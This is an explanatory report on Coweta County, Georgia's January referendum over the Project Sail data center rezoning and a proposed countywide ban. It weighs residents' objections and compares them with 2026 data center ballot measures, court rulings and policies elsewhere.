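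Cleaner engines are available. Johnson and Benoit recommend models that meet the federal Tier 4 standard, which cuts these pollutants by about 90 percent. Federal rules generally allow emergency generators to use older designs, so the county would probably have to require Tier 4 engines itself. Prologis has promised to explain its testing and emissions controls and to consider cleaner options "where practical," but that promise does not commit the company to any particular engine or limit.

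The power stations would emit far more carbon dioxide than the generators. If efficient gas plants supplied all 7.9 terawatt-hours, they would emit about 3 million metric tons a year. The actual amount would depend on how much power came from nuclear, solar and other sources. These emissions are a serious objection to the project, but moving the campus elsewhere in Georgia would not reduce them.

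### Construction

Swope says construction would add 4,000 trips a day on Highway 16 for up to ten years. That number is plausible for the busiest periods but seems too high as an average. Based on the consultants' figures for building costs, the project might employ about 850 construction workers in a typical year. If each drove alone, they would make 1,700 trips a day, and deliveries would add more. Once the campus was finished, its roughly 270 employees would make only about 540 trips a day.

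Robert Lytten, one of the plaintiffs, described the increase to WSB-TV as "about four thousand additional vehicles." If his number comes from Swope's figure, which counts trips, it roughly doubles the actual increase, because a vehicle that arrives and leaves makes two trips. Even half that many vehicles would have a large effect on a rural road. The roundabouts that the developer must pay for should help at two intersections, especially if it builds them before the heavy work begins.

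According to the lawsuit, blasting through bedrock could also damage homes and wells. Vibrations can crack walls and disturb the rock fractures that carry water to a well. The likelihood of damage depends on how close the blasting is and how large the charges are. The county could require inspections of nearby houses and wells before work starts, which would protect residents and shield the developer from false claims.

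A decade of construction would be hard on the neighbors even if every contractor followed the rules. For older residents, it could last the rest of their lives. Lassetter, who was 78 when she went to Nevada, does not expect to live to see the campus finished.

### Rural land

Coweta's 2021 comprehensive plan marks the site as "Rural Places," although county planners noted that the plan predates the data center boom, FOX 5 Atlanta reported. The plan's distinction between rural and industrial areas still applies to data centers because they are similar enough to other industry. If anything, the county has reason to revise the plan before approving a project much larger than the planners imagined.

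Supporters also argue that the area is already industrial. A Prologis vice president wrote to the head of the county's development authority that the site was next to a power station and "not a pristine wilderness area." The power station and its lines are there, but less than 1 percent of the site's perimeter borders the station, Plant Yates, by DeSmog's measurement. Most of the site's other neighbors are houses, farms and woods. Lassetter told the commissioners that the campus would be "an industrial island in a sea of nonindustrial land," The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

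Some residents moved in knowing about the plant. Brian Beck, who has lived off Wagers Mill Road for 20 years, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that people buy homes assuming zoning laws protect them. His point is fair, but zoning has never guaranteed that neighboring land will stay the same, because owners can always apply for a rezoning. The comprehensive plan is partly meant to help residents predict which applications will succeed.

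The developer's best reply is that about 80 percent of the site would stay green. Under Fisher's housing scenario, 585 houses on 829 acres would average 1.4 acres each, and their roads and yards could break up much more of the forest. Houses would fit the area's character better than nine enormous buildings, but they might be worse for deer and other wildlife. This comparison depends on whether anyone would really build the houses, and the campus compares less well with the woods as they are now.

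Swope fears that Project Sail would be "the tip of the iceberg," and that more industry would follow it to the western side of the county. New power equipment, wider roads and a successful rezoning nearby could make the next application easier. Developers proposed four more data centers in the county soon after the April vote, which gives the prediction some support. But the commissioners rejected Project Oak, so further approvals are not inevitable.

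Neighbors also expect their property values to fall. Laura Beth of Citizens for Rural Coweta says the project is already scaring off buyers, and Beth's family has postponed work on its house. Buyers are likely to be wary while the project's future is uncertain. A few residents' accounts are not enough to establish whether prices would fall after construction, or by how much. Any drop would probably be largest for the houses closest to the site.

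### Which objections support a countywide ban

Even the opponents' GoFundMe page, *Stop Project Sail*, calls data centers "essential to our society." An objection to data centers supports banning them from industrial land only if it still applies there and a narrower rule could not address it.

| Objection | Would it apply on existing industrial land? | Alternative to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Higher power bills | Yes | State rules on large users' contracts |
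| New power lines | Yes, and possibly more so | Building near existing lines |
| Water use | Yes | Closed-loop cooling and a daily limit |
| Damage to groundwater and wetlands | Depends on the site | Environmental study before approval |
| Noise and generator exhaust | Yes, but less far from homes | Wider buffers, noise limits and cleaner engines |
| Construction traffic | Yes, but less beside a highway | Road improvements before work starts |
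| Loss of rural land | No | Refusing to rezone rural land |

The objections about power bills and carbon emissions depend least on where a data center is built. They are also the hardest for a county to address, because the same companies could build elsewhere in Georgia and draw on the same grid. Someone who wants to slow the whole industry might still support a local ban in the hope that other counties would follow.

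A better local argument is that several campuses together could cause problems that one would not. This argument is not very persuasive for water. If the four later proposals were all as large as Project Sail and used the same cooling, the five campuses would need 1.5 million gallons a day, less than 6 percent of the river permit. The argument is more persuasive for electricity, because five campuses of that size would need 4,500 megawatts and probably many miles of new lines. A limit on the total size of data centers in the county would address that concern and still allow one on a suitable industrial site, but that option is not on the January ballot.

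## How voters and governments elsewhere have decided on data centers

Some voters in other states have had narrower choices that Coweta's ballot lacks, such as a size limit or a separate vote on each large project. Others have voted on a question much like one half of Coweta's. From January through November 2026, Americans voted on 47 local measures about data centers and chose the more restrictive side in 46, according to counts in the Ballotpedia article *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). None of those votes took place in Georgia.

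### The 2026 ballot measures

Forty-one of the 47 votes took place on November 3, the day of the midterm elections.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | All passed |
| Ban large data centers, or nearly all data centers | 12 | All passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | All passed |
| Apply zoning rules to land that had none | 2 | Both passed |
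| Require voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Both passed |
| Require financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Express opposition, with no legal force | 2 | Both passed |
| Express support, with no legal force | 7 | All failed |
| Allow data centers on particular land or advance one project | 6 | All failed |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Failed |

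Only the last row, for Harwood, North Dakota, shows a result that favored the industry. More than half of the November measures were in Ohio.

Coweta's proposed ban would be among the strictest. Partial bans were more than twice as common as full ones, and many of them set a limit of 25 megawatts. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modeled on a state constitutional amendment with that limit that the group Conserve Ohio hopes to put before voters in 2027, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Project Sail would need about 36 times as much power as the limit allows, so the same limit in Coweta would have blocked it while leaving room for a small data center in an industrial park.

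Most of the reported margins were large. In the Ohio village of Perry, more than 87 percent of voters backed the financial guarantees. Miller (2026) reported in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* that almost 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed data centers in an advisory vote, and that four Illinois townships voted against them by at least 74 percent. The vote was closer in Piqua, Ohio, where a ban passed by two to one.

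These places are not a random sample of the country, because residents usually collect signatures where a project has already angered people. The measures that reach a ballot therefore tend to have a good chance of passing. But opposition is also common elsewhere. A Gallup poll published in May found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their area (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). And in Boulder City, Nevada, voters refused when the city itself asked them to allow data centers on a piece of land.

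The results elsewhere are still a poor basis for predicting Coweta's vote, because Coweta has about 110,000 registered voters, many of whom live far from Sargent, and few of the other places were offered a project worth as much to local taxpayers.

### Votes most like Coweta's

Augusta Township, in southeast Michigan, voted on a rezoning much like the one for Project Sail. In July 2025 the township board unanimously rezoned 522 acres from agricultural and residential use to industrial so that Thor Equities, a New York developer, could build a data center. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the planning commission had recommended against the rezoning. Residents petitioned for a vote.

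On August 4, 2026, 2,314 people voted to overturn the rezoning and 269 voted to keep it, according to Washtenaw County's *UnOfficial Election Results* (2026). Almost 90 percent of the votes were against the rezoning, and turnout was 44 percent.

Four months later, another developer was exploring a project in the township. *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026) reported that Michigan regulators had linked preliminary site plans there to Panattoni, which is developing a Google data center in nearby Van Buren Township. The August vote had canceled one rezoning but had not prohibited data centers. This is the best available evidence supporting the Coweta organizers' decision to ask for a ban as well as a repeal, although Panattoni's plans are at an early stage and may not go ahead.

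Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, also voted on rezonings. The city council had rezoned four parcels, totaling more than 545 acres, from rural residential to light industrial, over the objections of residents and planning officials. Opponents filed 1,529 signatures to force a referendum, and in November about 80 percent of voters rejected all four changes.

Those votes may not stop the data center that prompted them. The parcels are near the site where Amazon Web Services wants to build, according to WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*, and the company might be able to build a campus without them. Coweta's question, by contrast, would repeal the zoning of the Project Sail land itself.

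Measure NDC in Monterey Park, a city in Southern California, is the closest match for the other half of Coweta's question. It passed earlier in 2026 with 88 percent of the vote, 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* described it as apparently the country's first data center ban enacted by voters.

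Only another public vote can reverse the ban in Monterey Park, California, whereas Coweta's commissioners could eventually repeal a ban themselves. Monterey Park's city council put the question on the ballot, so its officials were not in conflict with voters over the result.

### Trenton and the Ohio Supreme Court

In July 2026, five residents of Trenton, a city of about 15,000 people near Cincinnati, filed a petition to ban new data centers there. WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) reported that the ban would cover data centers above 25 megawatts. The residents wanted to put the ban in the city charter, the document that sets out how a city governs itself.

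The city council refused to put the petition on the ballot because of a dispute over the word "electors." The charter required signatures from 10 percent of electors, which the council took to mean all 8,197 registered voters. By that count, the petition needed 820 signatures, and the residents had 336 valid ones. The residents argued that the state constitution required signatures from only 10 percent of the people who had voted in the last city election. Since 1,277 people had voted, 128 signatures would be enough under their reading.

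At the start of September, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the residents. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) explains that the court, as in a 1996 case, read the constitution's section on charter petitions together with another section, which bases the signature count on votes cast. A city charter cannot set a higher requirement than the constitution does. Once the residents had enough signatures, the council had to send the question to voters.

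The council could have called a special election between 60 and 120 days after passing the necessary ordinance. But the county prosecutor warned in a letter that there was still time to use the November ballot, and the council approved the ballot question at the deadline, WCPO (2026) reported.

| | Trenton | Coweta County |
|---|---|---|
| What voters would change | City charter | County zoning code and one rezoning |
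| Signatures required | 10 percent of votes cast in the last city election | 10 percent of registered voters |
| Number required | 128 | 10,971 |
| Who sends the question to voters | City council | Probate judge |
| Election date | 60 to 120 days after the council's ordinance | 60 to 90 days after filing |
| How to undo the result | Another charter vote | Vote of the commissioners, possibly after a year, or another petition |

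The rule Trenton's council wanted is close to Georgia's. If Georgia instead based its signature requirement on votes cast, using Coweta's November 2025 election, organizers would have needed about 2,700 signatures, a quarter of the actual requirement. Georgia's higher requirement made the Coweta petition much harder to complete, but it also gives organizers a stronger claim to represent a large part of the county.

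Georgia's process gives local officials less power to obstruct a petition. Trenton's council opposed the residents in court, and the justices allowed a company building a data center in the city to join the case against the residents. Neither Coweta's commissioners nor Atlas could block the petition in probate court.

Trenton voters passed a ban on data centers by 80 percent to 20. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reported that the ban would block the city's plan to annex about 600 acres for an Amazon data center. Land annexed by Trenton would fall under the city's ban, whereas annexation in Coweta would remove land from a ban there.

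WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026) reported that Prologis, Project Sail's main backer, was already building a data center of nearly a million square feet for Amazon in Trenton. Nissley wrote that the vote put this project's future in question, but Rogelberg cited a local newspaper's view that the ban probably would not affect it. The newspaper's view seems more likely to be right, since Knobel's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (2026) describes the measure as a limit on new data centers. If Prologis finishes the building, Trenton will be an example of a ban that came too late to stop a project already under way.

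Prologis's Trenton site is in an industrial park, the sort of location that many of Project Sail's opponents told reporters they would accept. Four fifths of Trenton's voters supported the limit anyway. This gives some support to Commissioner Jeff Fisher's belief that people would fight data centers in industrial areas too. But Trenton was also considering a much larger Amazon project on land outside the city, and voters may have been thinking mainly of that.

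The court had ruled on another data center petition in August, this one from the village of Ashville. An official there had refused to certify the petition, which challenged an agreement with EdgeConneX, because the village had passed the agreement as emergency legislation. The justices ordered the official to send the petition to the county elections board, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. They did not decide whether the agreement was an "administrative action," which Ohio voters cannot overturn. Atlas could try a similar argument, that the Project Sail rezoning was administrative, though Georgia law is less favorable to that argument.

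Ashville's residents got to vote on the agreement and rejected it. Rogelberg describes the result as blocking a campus already under construction. Bonatesta describes the measure more narrowly, as a vote on a summary of terms to guide the village's negotiations with the company. Rejecting those terms could weaken the project without making it illegal to build.

### Petitions that never reached voters

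Ballotpedia's near-perfect record for restrictions counts only the measures that got as far as a vote. An April version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several petitions that ran into trouble earlier:

- In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of an annexation and a rezoning collected about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.
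- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition against a 600-acre campus because it lacked legal descriptions of the land.
- In Mason, Michigan, the city council repealed the data center ordinance that residents were petitioning against. The mayor pointed out that the council could simply pass it again.

In June, a judge blocked a referendum on a data center zone in Frederick County, Maryland, partly because of the petition's wording. The county had adopted the zone near Adamstown, and opponents collected 21,029 valid signatures, well above the 15,611 they needed. The judge ruled that the county charter did not allow the vote and that the petition lacked a "full and accurate text of the law." The Supreme Court of Maryland, the state's highest court, upheld the decision on June 30 in a brief order, *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026).

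Only the wording problem could trouble Coweta, whose petition also had to contain the exact language of the change.

The Frederick petition still led to a pause. On July 1, the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, cited the number of people who had signed it when she stopped new data center applications until the end of the year (MeriTalk, 2026). Projects with earlier approvals are exempt. If a Georgia court threw out a yes vote in Coweta, the commissioners would face similar pressure to respond, but a pause like Frederick's would come too late to affect Project Sail's rezoning.

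Opponents of a data center in Saline Township, Michigan, lost their chance at a referendum when the township board reversed its January 2026 rezoning of the land, which left them with no rezoning to petition against. Related Digital planned the $7 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, and a lawsuit ended in a consent judgment, a court-approved settlement. The township's attorney said the project could still proceed under the settlement, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported.

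A settlement like this is a more realistic danger for Coweta's organizers than anything in the Maryland case, because most of the commissioners who would have to defend a yes vote supported the project. But a court might refuse to let the county give up in a settlement what voters had decided.

### Georgia's proposed pause and its new governor

In 2026, four Georgia lawmakers, including Romman and Ridley, proposed *House Bill 1012*. *House Bill 1012* would have barred counties and cities statewide from issuing permits for new data centers until March 1, 2027, but exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026. The bill called data centers a "valuable economic resource" but said the state needed time to understand their effects on natural resources and the environment.

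The bill did not become law. It probably would not have prevented the Project Sail rezoning, because a rezoning is not a permit. It could have delayed construction, but only until seven weeks after the January vote.

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a government relations firm, says communities across the country have since turned to ballot measures as an alternative. In November, voters in Maine passed three local moratoriums and a partial ban.

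Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned on pausing data center development, Hansen reported. She can pause some state incentives by executive order and has said she will, but local governments control zoning. Halting construction would probably require a law like House Bill 1012. If legislators passed one with a similar exemption for existing permits, it could delay Project Sail even after a no vote, since there have been no reports that the campus has its building permits. The law would not cancel the rezoning or prevent the project once the pause ended.

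Hansen also reported that polls have found deep distrust of AI and data centers in Georgia. Nationally, more than half of midterm voters told pollsters that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Miller. The question combined AI with data centers, but someone worried about AI taking jobs might not object to a data center nearby. None of these polls measured opinion in Coweta.

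### Effingham County and other local decisions

Commissioners in Effingham County, near Savannah, have supported a much larger project, OpenAI's Project Camellia. It would cover 1,400 acres and could need up to 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, about three and a half times as much as Project Sail.

On August 4, 2026, about a week or two after OpenAI announced the project, the Effingham commissioners changed the zoning code to allow data centers on land already zoned for industry, so they did not have to rezone rural land. Three residents sued in September, alleging that the county skipped two required public hearings, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). They also say the county manager signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI. Their lawsuit asks a judge to void the code change but does not ask the judge to halt the project.

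On November 17 the commissioners approved a preliminary site plan. Effingham's approach avoids one of the main objections to Project Sail because the land was already zoned industrial, but the neighbors are still not satisfied. The plaintiffs say the campus would be next to an elementary school and houses, so industrial zoning does not necessarily keep a data center away from homes.

Effingham residents could petition to repeal the August code change, and the Sapelo Island ruling would support them. But a petition might be too slow. OpenAI's project went from announcement to an approved site plan in about four months, while Coweta's petition drive and the wait for its election will together have taken at least five and a half. By the time Effingham held a vote, OpenAI might have a good claim to a vested right.

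Commissioners in neighboring Bulloch County, by contrast, have imposed a moratorium on data centers and plan to ban them. Statesboro, the county seat, has instead written rules for data center campuses and required a special permit. Companies that Bulloch turns away may be welcome across the county line, where their data centers would still draw on Georgia Power's grid and could still affect Bulloch's roads and air.

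Elected officials elsewhere have banned data centers without a referendum. *Bayonne says no to new data centers* (Brodner, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the city joined more than 30 other New Jersey municipalities that had done so. Bayonne's mayor had made the issue part of a campaign platform. Coweta's commissioners could also pass a ban without a referendum, but three of the five have already voted for two large data centers.

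### Whether voters should decide

One argument for a public vote is that residents should consent to a data center campus, because it can change their area for decades and they have to live with the construction, noise and traffic. Conserve Ohio argued after the November elections that communities overwhelmingly say no to large data centers when they "have a say." In Frederick County, Elizabeth Bauer, a retired human resources director, started the petition committee because she thought that if the county council would not act for residents, they should be able to decide for themselves, according to Sierra Club's *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and Defending Democracy*.

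This argument has more force in Coweta than in most places, because the three commissioners who approved Project Sail will not face voters until 2028, when construction could be well under way. In Piqua, by contrast, on the day voters passed a ban, they also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center.

A countywide vote would not show whether the people who would live beside the campus consent to it. Most of Coweta's voters would share in the tax revenue but live too far away to hear the fans. If they rejected the ban, they would be imposing the project on Sargent's residents just as the commissioners did, though with a better claim to speak for the county. People who support the referendum because they want residents' consent should be prepared to accept that result.

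Opponents of deciding by referendum stress the value of judging each project separately. Commissioners can listen to evidence, ask for changes and attach conditions, while voters can only accept or reject a proposal as written. Coweta's commissioners, for example, attached 17 conditions to Project Sail and rejected Project Oak.

Frederick County officials also argued for careful planning. According to Conduit Street's *Judge Quashes Frederick Data Center Referendum Petition* (2026), they spent months studying data centers, particularly those in Loudoun County, Virginia, and used what they learned to limit sprawl and set environmental standards. A referendum could have undone those limits and standards without replacing them.

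This is a good argument against the countywide ban, which applies to sites nobody has proposed yet. It is less convincing as a defense of the Project Sail rezoning, because voters have had almost two years to learn about that project and the commissioners have already made their case-by-case judgment.

Another objection is that data centers serve people far beyond the county that hosts them. If every county refused them, Georgians would still want online medical records and AI services, and the servers would have to go somewhere. Local voters have little reason to consider this, and neither do county commissioners, since only Coweta's voters elect them. The objection is therefore an argument for the state, rather than the county, to decide where data centers should go, which Georgia's legislature has so far left to local governments.

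If turnout is low, a small share of the county could decide the question in January. A special election may also favor opponents of data centers, because people who expect to live next to one have a stronger reason to vote than people who might get a slightly lower tax bill.

Low turnout is not inevitable. In April, nearly 51 percent of registered voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted on tax districts for large developments, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026). Turnout in Augusta Township was 44 percent, which in Coweta would mean about 48,000 voters. But both places voted on the same day as other contests, whereas Coweta is holding a special election.

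The industry has responded mainly by promising to do better. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that controversies over power, water and size can obscure the economic benefits of data centers, such as property tax revenue and well-paid jobs. But he acknowledged that the industry "needs to do more to develop that trust with local communities." His point about tax revenue is stronger than the one about jobs, at least for Project Sail, which would employ only about 270 people. Neither is a reason to keep the decision from the public, since a company confident in the benefits could make the same case to voters.

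Some places have found a middle course by giving voters a decision on each large project:

- Port Washington now needs voter approval for any new tax district above $10 million. The measure passed with 66 percent of the vote, after the city had already approved a $458 million district. Its backers told reporters that it could be a model for other communities, according to Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*.
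- Grove City, Ohio, requires a vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Project Sail would exceed the first two limits but not the third.
- A proposed Massachusetts law would require approval from two thirds of local voters, along with guarantees on electricity costs and water, according to Ballotpedia News' *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* (2026). It could not reach the ballot until 2028.

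A rule like Grove City's would have suited the many Coweta residents who oppose Project Sail but would accept a data center on a better site. Residents also would not have had to collect 11,000 signatures each time. But developers might spend years and millions of dollars on a plan before learning whether voters would allow it, and some would probably choose a county where five commissioners decide instead.
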